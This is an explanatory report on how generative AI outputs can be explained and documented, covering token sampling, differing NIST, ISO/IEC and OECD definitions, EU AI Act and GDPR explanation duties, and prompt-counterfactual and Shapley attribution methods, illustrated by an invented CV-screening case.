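# Explaining and documenting generative AI models: methods, limits, and the trade-offs between transparency, explainability and interoperability

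## What transparency, explainability and interoperability mean for a generative model

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The best known are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to continue the text a user supplies. Companies use generative models in products that sort job applications, summarise medical notes or draft letters to customers. People who buy, regulate or are affected by these products ask how they work and why they gave a particular result.

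Transparency means disclosing how developers built and tested a model or system, how people use it, and that a machine produced its output. Explainability is the ability to tell people, in terms they can use, why a system produced a given output. Interoperability is the ability of a format, marking, interface or legal document from one place to work in another. Official texts define all three terms less neatly, and they disagree in ways that matter to anyone who must comply with more than one text.

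The following case and its numbers are invented. A logistics company advertises for a payroll analyst and receives 400 applications. It screens them with a second company's recruiting software, which relies on a third company's language model. For each applicant, the software combines its standing instructions, the job advertisement and the applicant's CV into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model returns a short assessment ending in "invite", "hold" or "reject". A recruiter reads the assessments and rarely opens a CV marked "reject". One applicant has six years of payroll experience and a fourteen-month gap in her employment, which she spent caring for a newborn. Her CV does not explain the gap. The company rejects her, and she writes to ask why.

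### How a model produces text and images

A language model works on tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given any sequence of tokens, the model scores every entry in the vocabulary, with higher scores for entries that fit better as the next token. Nearly all current language models compute these scores with a Transformer, a neural network design that *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) outlines. Its characteristic operation, self-attention, turns each token's list of numbers into a weighted sum over the sequence, with weights that depend on the tokens present. As a result, "gap" gets different numbers after "employment" than after "funding".

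The softmax function converts scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the model has written its assessment of the payroll applicant as far as "Recommendation:" and, for simplicity, that there are only three possible next tokens. "Reject" has a score of 2, "hold" 1 and "invite" 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program that runs the model then draws one token at random with those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end.

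Developers can make the draw more or less random by changing the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "reject" rises from 0.67 to 0.87. At 2, it falls to 0.51. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1.

Many image generators work by repeated denoising. In training, developers add random noise to pictures and the network learns to estimate what they added. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, subtracts part of the estimate and repeats, often dozens of times. A numerical encoding of the prompt steers each estimate. The broad layout tends to emerge in the early steps and fine texture in the late ones. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. If the prompt asks for a nurse and the picture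 shows a woman, there may be no single step that determined the nurse's gender.

### Why these outputs are harder to explain than a classifier's

An older kind of screening program would have been a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a few classes. It might take twelve columns of data, such as years of experience, highest qualification and distance from the workplace, and return "shortlist" or "reject". Someone who wants to explain a result can change each value in turn and record what happens. Herrera (2025) observes in *Making Sense of the Unsensible* that traditional models can often be explained through fixed features or rules, while probabilistic text generation makes it harder to say what form an explanation should take. A classifier built on a large neural network can be just as opaque inside as a generative model, but the question put to it is better defined.

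The payroll applicant's information is not divided into columns. The prompt may run to 1,500 tokens, and nothing in it determines whether to examine individual tokens, sentences or whole job entries. TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, also includes the absence of a factor among the possible causes of a decision (ISO/IEC, 2025). An absence in a table is an empty cell, but in a CV it could be anything the applicant did not write.

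The output raises a different problem, because the model computes each token's probability from the prompt and all the tokens it has already produced. The probability of a whole assessment is the product of these probabilities. If the model happens to sample an early token that starts a sentence about the employment gap, that sentence becomes part of the input for the rest, and "reject" may well become more probable at the end. An explanation of the last word that mentions only the CV would then leave out one of its causes, the model's own earlier words.

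Chance also makes the applicant's question ambiguous. With probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, two runs from the same point agree on the recommendation only about half the time, and about 33 runs in 100 would give her something other than "reject". She could be asking why "reject" had a probability of 0.67, which depends on the prompt and the model, or why this particular run produced "reject" and not "hold", which was decided by the random draw. A temperature of zero removes the draw, but the result can still depend on how the software maker worded its instructions.

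Herrera lists contrastivity among the qualities of a good explanation, meaning that it should show why a model chose one class over another. The three permitted words give the applicant such a contrast for the recommendation. The paragraph of reasoning above it has no similar list of alternatives, since the model could have produced any of a vast number of other paragraphs.

### Where the official definitions disagree

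*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability by the questions they can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in a system. Explainability concerns the underlying mechanisms and can answer "how" the system reached a decision. Interpretability can answer "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user, given the system's purpose.

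ISO/IEC defines explainability differently, as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This puts the "why" under explainability, and ISO/IEC does not separate explainability from interpretability. In the traditional research usage that Atakishiyev and colleagues report, interpretability is how far a person can understand a model's inner workings without further processing, and explainability covers the secondary methods used to explain why a model too complex for that produced its output. NIST therefore places the "why" under interpretability, while most of the people who build the methods place it under explainability. NIST's own usage has also changed. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) tied interpretability to whether an output helps someone make a meaningful decision.

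The research usage seems the most useful for generative models because it distinguishes a reason that an applicant can use from an engineer's understanding of part of the neural network, and either can exist without the other.

The gap between NIST and ISO/IEC looks smaller on transparency, but it has practical consequences. NIST measures transparency by the extent to which information about a system and its outputs "is available" to the people who interact with it. ISO/IEC requires that appropriate information "is communicated" to the relevant stakeholders, and notes that an earlier standard said "made available". An employer that posts a description of its screening software on a little-visited web page has arguably met NIST's definition, but it does not meet ISO/IEC's until the description reaches the applicants. NIST cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair,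 and ISO/IEC warns that disclosing the wrong things can breach privacy, security or confidentiality. A separate standard, ISO/IEC (2025), addresses what a disclosure should contain and sets out a taxonomy of information elements.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines neither transparency nor explainability. Its non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) puts both under one principle and lists what disclosure should achieve. People should gain a general understanding of AI systems and know when they are dealing with one, including at work. "Where feasible and useful", they should get plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output. People harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it. The condition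 "where feasible and useful" applies only to information about how the output was produced. Read literally, the principle means that a company that cannot explain why its AI system rejected an applicant should still give the applicant enough information to challenge the rejection, though it is not obvious what that information would be without an explanation.

None of these texts is final. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) announces a revision and notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those instructions do not affect the definitions above.

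### Two senses of interoperability

Interoperability is not on NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the OECD uses the word in two senses without defining it. In its recommendation, the OECD asks governments to promote global technical standards for interoperable AI in one clause, and to work together on interoperable governance and policy in another. Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024) make the distinction explicit in *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. They write that people often take the word to mean that different systems communicate and work together, but that it can also cover how laws, codes and standards from different places do so.

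In the technical sense, the recruiting software is interoperable if its maker can replace one company's language model with another's without rewriting the interface, or if the employer's archive can read the software's exported log files. A hidden marking in a generated image is interoperable if other companies' detectors can find it. In the regulatory sense, a record is interoperable if the software maker can write it once and have authorities in several countries accept it. A record can be interoperable in one sense but not the other. For example, two regulators may accept the same scanned document even though no program can parse it. A correctly formatted machine-readable file may still be rejected abroad because the second country sorts AI systems into different risk categories.

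Regulatory progress has been modest. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in laws or guidance. A common definition is about the minimum that a shared record needs. Friedman Levy and colleagues found no comprehensive global framework to coordinate the various regimes, and they recommend work on "semantic interoperability", a common understanding of key legal terms. The terms used for explanation do not yet have a common understanding. If a form had a box labelled "interpretability", someone following NIST would explain what the output means, while a researcher would describe the model's internals. Someone following ISO/IEC would probably repeat their answer for "explainability".

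"Interoperability" and "interpretability" look so alike that people often write one for the other, which adds to the confusion. Interpretability is about whether a person can understand a model, while interoperability is about whether two systems or two sets of rules can work together. A label that every image viewer can read may not explain why the picture looks as it does, and a decision tree small enough to follow by eye may be stored in a file format that only one vendor's software opens.

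### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Suppose the employer writes to the applicant that the post asks for experience with two payroll systems and her CV lists one. This statement is correct, easy to follow and sounds like a reason. Suppose someone then reruns the screening many times with altered CVs. Adding a second payroll system lowers the probability of "reject" from 0.67 to 0.65, while closing the employment gap lowers it from 0.67 to 0.30.

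Herrera calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its result, and plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing. He adds truthfulness, meaning agreement with external facts or with the source text. The employer's letter is plausible and truthful, but it fails because it is not faithful. A complete print-out of the network's internal numbers would fail in the opposite way, since it would be faithful but useless to her.

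The ISO/IEC specification counts both rationales and justifications as explanations, provided they are in a form humans can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process, while a justification is sufficient to choose the decision but assumes nothing about what actually affected it. An explanation therefore doesn't have to be faithful to the system's inner workings. For an end user, it can even favour comprehension and control over faithfulness, by picking out aspects of the input that the user can change.

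This view has some merit, since the applicant cannot change the model and she can learn a second payroll system. But if her career gap caused the rejection, she will spend months on a course and be rejected again. A complaint that the screening penalises parents also depends on what caused the output, which a justification does not show. For someone who wants to contest a decision, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none, because it sends her after the wrong cause.

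### Five parties and their questions

The language model developer and the recruiting software maker are both providers, meaning firms that develop a model or system and place it on the market. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The applicant does not use the system and is what ISO/IEC calls an "AI subject", a stakeholder it lists separately from the "AI user". In this invented case, these four parties and the regulator differ in what they want and what they can see.

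| Party | Its question | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Does the model treat employment gaps this way in general, and what should we change? | The model's internals and training data; not how the employer uses the assessments |
| Software maker | Did our instructions cause this, or the model underneath? | The full prompt and the output; not the model's internals |
| Employer | Can we rely on these assessments, and what do we tell her? | The advertisement, the CV and the assessment; not the standing instructions |
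| Applicant | Why did you reject me, and what would have changed the result? | Her own CV and the rejection |
| Regulator | Do comparable applicants get comparable treatment, and can the companies prove it? | Whatever the law lets it demand |

The applicant needs what ISO/IEC calls a local explanation, an account of a single result. The regulator mostly needs a global explanation, which describes how the model typically behaves. So does the model provider, who can learn little from one rejection at one company. An explanation of one kind may not answer the other kind of question. Even if the model marks down employment gaps on average, this applicant may have been rejected for another reason, and a single rejection that was caused by a gap does not establish a pattern.

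The difficulty in the right-hand column is harder to resolve. The applicant asks the employer, which has neither the standing instructions nor access to the model. To answer faithfully, the employer has to get the exact prompt and settings from the software maker, which may need the model provider to confirm which version of the model ran that day. If any of the three kept no record, or kept one that the others cannot read, the employer can still write her a plausible letter but cannot check that it is accurate.

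## Working out what must be explained, and to whom

Before the logistics company asks anyone to investigate the model, it has to find out whether the law entitles the rejected applicant to an explanation and, if so, what must be explained. It can settle most of this by answering the following five questions in order.

1. What was the decision? The model's "reject" is an output. The decision is the company's refusal to consider her further, and rights to an explanation usually attach to the decision.
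2. What role does each company have? The law gives different duties to the firm that sells a system and the firm that uses it.
3. Which laws apply? This depends on the country, the field (hiring or lending, for example) and the date.
4. Who will receive the explanation? It may be the applicant, a business customer or an authority.
5. What must the explanation contain?

### Roles and risk classes in the EU AI Act

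The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a company that markets a system under its own name counts as a provider, even if someone else developed the system for it. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU.

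A company can change roles without meaning to. If the employer had pasted the 400 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot with its own screening instructions, it would probably have become the provider of a recruitment system under Article 25. The chatbot's original provider would then have to cooperate with the employer. Under the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, that cooperation includes documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

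The Act imposes its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it calls "high-risk". Some are products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Others have a use listed in Annex III, which includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that does not materially influence decisions, but never one that profiles people. Software that analyses a CV to assess how well someone would do a job is profiling under almost any interpretation, so the recruiting software is high-risk.

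### What the Act requires for the employer, the authorities and the applicant

Article 13 sets out what the software maker owes the employer. A provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. The instructions cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. "Where applicable", they also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

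Under that qualification, a software maker could tell the employer what "hold" means, how often the software is wrong and when to distrust it, without providing a way to find out why one applicant got "reject". Article 13 is therefore closer to NIST's interpretability, which concerns what an output means to its user, than to an explanation of what caused the output.

Article 11 requires a provider to prepare technical documentation for authorities. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and their rationale, what the system optimises for, any pre-trained model from another company, the origin of the training data, and test results, including tests for discriminatory effects. The documentation describes the system as a whole and need not mention the applicant, who has no right under Annex IV to see it. Since the 2026 amendment, providers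 with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover may use a simplified form, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview by a privacy think tank.

Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer takes the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a safety component of critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

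Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, call the Article 86 right to an explanation the AI Act's only individual right in the strict sense. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations. They argue that it covers any use of a system that could by its nature substantially influence the result, even if a human makes the final decision. Recital 171, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is narrower and refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner add that Article 86 does not apply if the provider's system as a whole falls under the Article 6(3) exemption, but a deployer, such as an employer, cannot avoid explaining a decision by claiming that it used a high-risk system only in a minor way.

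### Which duties apply already

The 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies involved. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The table shows the position for recruitment software.

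| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h): information about the logic of an automated decision | Employer to applicant | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of an individual decision | Employer to applicant | 2 August 2026 on its face, but doubtful for existing systems |
| AI Act, Article 26(11): notice that a high-risk system is in use | Employer to applicant | 2 December 2027 |
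| AI Act, Article 13: interpretable output and instructions for use | Software maker to employer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | Software maker to authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 25(4): written agreement on information and technical access | Model provider and software maker to each other | 2 December 2027 |

For high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I, the Chapter III duties start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 covers these systems only if Annex III also lists them. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and most of its Article 50 rules on disclosing AI-generated content began to apply in August 2026.

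Article 86 is the difficult entry because two other provisions make it doubtful that the right it grants already exists. Taken alone, the article would mean that it does. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment neither changes nor postpones it. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date of 2 August 2026 still stands for provisions without a date of their own.

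The first is Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk and does not apply to them until December 2027. An employer could argue that no system is "high-risk" under Annex III before then, so Article 86 has nothing to cover. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which anyone can already read. Wendehorst and Dorffner wrote before the amendment, but they report a prevailing view that Article 86 depends on Article 6 for its meaning, and that view would help the employer.

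Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date. "Operator" includes deployers. The clause makes an exception for the prohibited practices in Article 5 but none for Article 86. On the wording, an employer using software first sold in 2026 would owe no explanation under Article 86 now, or even after December 2027, unless the software's design changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

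The grace period can arguably be read more narrowly, so that it does not cover Article 86. Recital 39 of the amendment presents it as time for providers, who would otherwise have to redesign and certify products already on sale, and explaining a decision requires no redesign. The law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), likewise describes the grace period as relief from the postponed high-risk obligations, and Article 86 is not one of the postponed provisions. But the text refers to "this Regulation", and an applicant who relied on the recital's purpose would be arguing against fairly plain words. Article 86 seems to be formally in force but to apply to few, if any, of the systems employers use today.

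Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports that critics saw a structural gap in Article 111 while the amendment was still under negotiation. Recital 39 arguably widens the gap, because the grace period depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, and later units share it. This rule suits machines with a fixed design, but recruiting software built on a language model changes more often. Replacing the underlying model looks like a significant design change, but it is much less clear whether rewriting one sentence of the standing instructions is one, even if the new sentence reverses hundreds of recommendations.

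### The GDPR right and the Vienna credit score

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies regardless of these dates. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and to information about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process the data, must provide this information. The leading judgment on what it must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

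A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told CK, which was that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, refused to do so because it considered the company's explanation sufficient, although the company had added nothing since the decision.

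CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to say what she should receive. The expert said she should get at least the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also said the company should give her a list of other scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. She had reason to check, because the information she had already received implied very good creditworthiness, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month.

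The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. It did not adopt the expert's list as a general rule. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the test is whether the person can understand and challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

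ISO/IEC would accept a justification like the employer's letter about a second payroll system as an explanation, but the Court's word "actually" seems to rule it out. Article 15(1)(h) thus comes close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful.

The Court also prescribed a procedure for trade secrets. A controller that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that national law cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* interprets the ruling as making the Austrian exclusion unlawful.

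Someone assessing a trade secret claim can start with the EU's definition, which requires that the information be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who took reasonable steps to keep it so. They can then ask whether the explanation needs to reveal the secret at all. A company can often keep its formula secret and still say which data influenced the result and what change would have altered it. If the explanation can't avoid the secret, the authority or court has to weigh the person's need to check the decision against the harm from disclosure. The GDPR's preamble rules out a refusal to provide any information.

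The right is only certain to apply to decisions covered by Article 22, those "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as one example. Wendehorst and Dorffner explain that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human involved lacks the training or authority to depart from the automated proposal. They add that in late 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice extended the article to scores on which another company's decision heavily depends. Even so, an employer whose recruiters carefully read every CV can owe the applicant less under the GDPR than one whose recruiters approve whatever the software returns. Article 86's doubtful status matters because it was meant to cover the careful employer too.

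### Credit notices in the United States and South Korea's AI Basic Act

US law has required lenders to give reasons since long before language models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the duty also requires a kind of faithfulness. Because the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, it does not depend on the guidance on complex algorithms that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in 2022 and 2023.

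The notices are short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" would be a sufficient reason. CK would have learned more from a good answer under the GDPR, but American borrowers get their reasons without having to sue over what "meaningful" means.

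The duty covers credit, not hiring. Another US statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires employers to notify applicants they reject because of a background report from an outside agency. The employer must identify the agency and explain how to dispute the report, but does not have to give its reasons for the rejection.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year on fines. It treats AI used for judgments such as hiring and loan screening as "high-impact". Businesses responsible for such systems must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data, as far as technically feasible. The Act also states, as a general principle, that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria.

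The Korean duty is broader than Article 86 because it covers training data, but weaker because it requires an explanation only as far as is feasible. A company that could not determine why its language model preferred one CV might therefore have a defence in Korea, whereas in the EU a system's complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining it. The Korean duties also fall on businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products and services. An employer that only uses purchased software may count as a "user", which would leave responsibility for the plan with the software maker, a company the applicant has no dealings with.

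### Why none of these laws prescribes a method

The EU provisions and the Korean Act specify what an explanation should achieve and roughly what it should contain, but not how to find the reasons. Regulation B comes closest to doing so. Its commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

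The expert's list in the Vienna case is a good argument for defining the duty to explain by its purpose and leaving the method open, so that the duty can still apply when the technology changes. The list suits a scorecard, which has a formula, a fixed set of factors and a value for each. A language model also has a formula, but it involves billions of numbers, and no part of it assigns eight points for continuous employment. If the Court had made the list a general rule, recruiters using language models would have had to hand over material that nobody could use. The American calculations have the same weakness, since they need a separate score for each factor.

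The same case also supports the opposite view, that a method should be prescribed. Without one, the enforcing authority could accept "equal weighting" as an explanation, and CK was still in court more than five years after winning her first judgment. Different methods can also give different main reasons for the same output, and the company that chooses the method has an interest in which reason it gives. An employer might prefer a method that attributes a rejection to a missing qualification over one that attributes it to a career break. The applicant could not know that the employer had this choice, and a regulator comparing employers that used different methods would also be comparing the methods.

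Technical standards may eventually narrow the choice of method. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, but those could leave the method open. A better compromise would be to let companies choose their method but require them to show that changing the stated reason changes the output. The payroll letter would fail this check. Regulation B already does something similar when it accepts any method whose results match those of two known ones.

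### The procedure applied to the rejected applicant

In this invented case, the employer and the applicant are both in Austria, the recruiting software first went on sale in March 2026, and the rejection arrived in October 2026.

The decision to be explained is the employer's refusal to consider her, and she will send her request to the employer. The employer is the deployer under the AI Act and the controller under the GDPR. The software maker is probably its processor, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf and must help it answer such requests. This duty to help matters because the AI Act's rules on sharing information along the supply chain do not start until December 2027.

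Whether she has a right under the GDPR depends on what the recruiter did. If the software marked 250 of the 400 applications "reject", and the recruiter opened five of those CVs and changed no result, the employer would struggle to show that a human decided her case, even if it had a policy that humans make the decisions. If the recruiter had opened all 250 and changed thirty, she would probably have to rely on Article 86, which is a weak basis because of the software's age. In either case she can ask for a copy of the personal data the employer holds on her, which should include the model's written assessment.

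If Article 15(1)(h) applies, the employer normally has one month to reply. It should tell her that software using a language model assessed her CV, what the recruiter did with the assessment, which information about her counted, and what difference other information would have made. The Court's suggestion for the last part fits a system that gives the same answer every time. This model's answers vary, so the employer could write that applications like hers get a result other than "reject" about 33 times in 100, and that the figure would be 70 without the employment gap and 35 with a second payroll system. These figures could support a discrimination complaint.

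The software maker may object that its standing instructions are a trade secret. The employer cannot refuse her an explanation simply by repeating that objection. If it cannot explain the result without revealing the instructions, it has to obtain them and submit them to the data protection authority or a court. It also needs them to produce the figures of 33, 70 and 35, which can only come from rerunning the same prompt many times with parts of her CV changed.

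## Explaining an output by its prompt

Rerunning the screening on altered versions of the applicant's CV is one of several methods that divide the prompt into parts and estimate how much each part contributed to the output.

The methods differ in the access they need. Anyone who can send a prompt and read the reply can edit the text and compare the results. Other methods need the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, or the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The software maker can edit the full prompt and can read the probabilities if the model provider's interface returns them, but only the model provider has the weights. None of the methods relies on the model's stated reasons or traces an output to the training data.

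### Editing the prompt and reading the output

The simplest experiment is to remove a fact from the prompt, run the model again and compare the two outputs. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) gives four reasons why counterfactual methods built for classifiers cannot do this with a language model. First, the output is text, not a class. Second, word order in the prompt matters. Third, a tester can delete, mask or paraphrase a passage, and each choice may give a different answer. Fourth, the same prompt can produce a different output on the next run.

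Their solution is to run each prompt many times and pass every output to a classifier that scores one characteristic, such as toxicity. Recruiting software needs only a trivial classifier that reads the recommendation. The tester then combines the scores into one figure, for example the share of runs that end in "reject". A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of prompt parts whose removal brings that figure below a chosen threshold, provided that no smaller set within it would do the same. Their algorithm, PCE-1, has four steps:

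1. Run the original prompt several times and score the outputs. If the figure does not exceed the threshold, there is nothing to explain.
2. Replace one word or sentence with underscores, run the prompt the same number of times and record the new figure. Repeat this for every word or sentence.
3. Report each part whose masking alone brings the figure below the threshold.
4. Combine the remaining parts into pairs and then larger sets, testing the smallest first, until the search has found enough explanations or run out of time.

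At a threshold of 0.5, closing the payroll applicant's employment gap counts as an explanation, and adding a second payroll system does not.

Goethals and colleagues tried the algorithm on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In the first test, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled each story left, centre or right. Both models wrote right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs when given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate. Masking "RFK" lowered Llama's count to three. Masking "Trump" lowered OLMo's count to zero, and masking the word "to" lowered it to one.

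They then tested whether these words had the same effect in new headlines. OLMo wrote right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time from 100 new headlines rich in the 20 most implicated words, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%. The synonym result is the better evidence because it compares the same headlines with and without the words. Even so, the classifier might have reacted to a name that the model copied from the headline into the story.

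The other two tests gave weaker support. Prompts made from words in the toxicity explanations led to toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts made from any words in the most toxic prompts. That difference is much smaller than the reported standard deviations of 15.7 and 13.6 percentage points. In the third test, paraphrasing the sentences the algorithm had selected lowered an average negative-sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31.

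The algorithm often finds several explanations for one output. On the headlines, it found an average of 3.1 for Llama and 4.8 for OLMo, with a maximum of five. An employer could therefore truthfully give the least embarrassing one. Sometimes no edit brings the figure below the threshold, for instance because the model rejects nearly everyone. The cause is then probably something the tester did not edit, such as the software maker's standing instructions, or the model itself.

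### Dividing a probability among the facts

Counting outputs over many runs is slow. If the interface returns probabilities and the model writes its recommendation first, the software maker can read the probability of "reject" from a single run of each edited prompt. Some interfaces don't return probabilities, so the software maker has to estimate them by counting.

A second invented applicant's CV contains an employment gap and a postcode in a poor district. The probability of "reject" is 0.2 with neither fact, 0.5 with the gap alone, 0.3 with the postcode alone and 0.8 with both, so the two facts together raise it by 0.6.

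Leave-one-out removes one fact from the full prompt and records the fall in probability. Removing the gap lowers it from 0.8 to 0.3, a fall of 0.5. Removing the postcode lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, a fall of 0.3. The two falls add up to 0.8, more than the total change of 0.6, because the facts interact. The gap alone adds 0.3 and the postcode alone adds 0.1, so the remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present. Removing either fact eliminates that 0.2, so leave-one-out counts it twice.

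Shapley values avoid the double counting. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The method adds the facts to the prompt one at a time, records how much each one changes the probability when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For fact *i* among *n* facts, where *N* is the set of all the facts and *v*(*S*) is the probability of "reject" when the prompt contains only the facts in set *S*, the formula is

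$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before fact *i*. With two facts there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half.

| Fact | Change if added first | Change if added second | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
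| Postcode | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The Shapley values add up to the total change because they split the shared 0.2 equally. But an applicant who wants to know what would have happened without the gap needs the leave-one-out figure of 0.5, since the Shapley value of 0.4 doesn't correspond to any single edit of her CV.

Leave-one-out does worse when facts duplicate each other. Suppose a CV shows a gap in its dates, a covering note mentions the same gap, and either one alone raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Removing just one changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores both at zero, while their Shapley values are 0.3 each.

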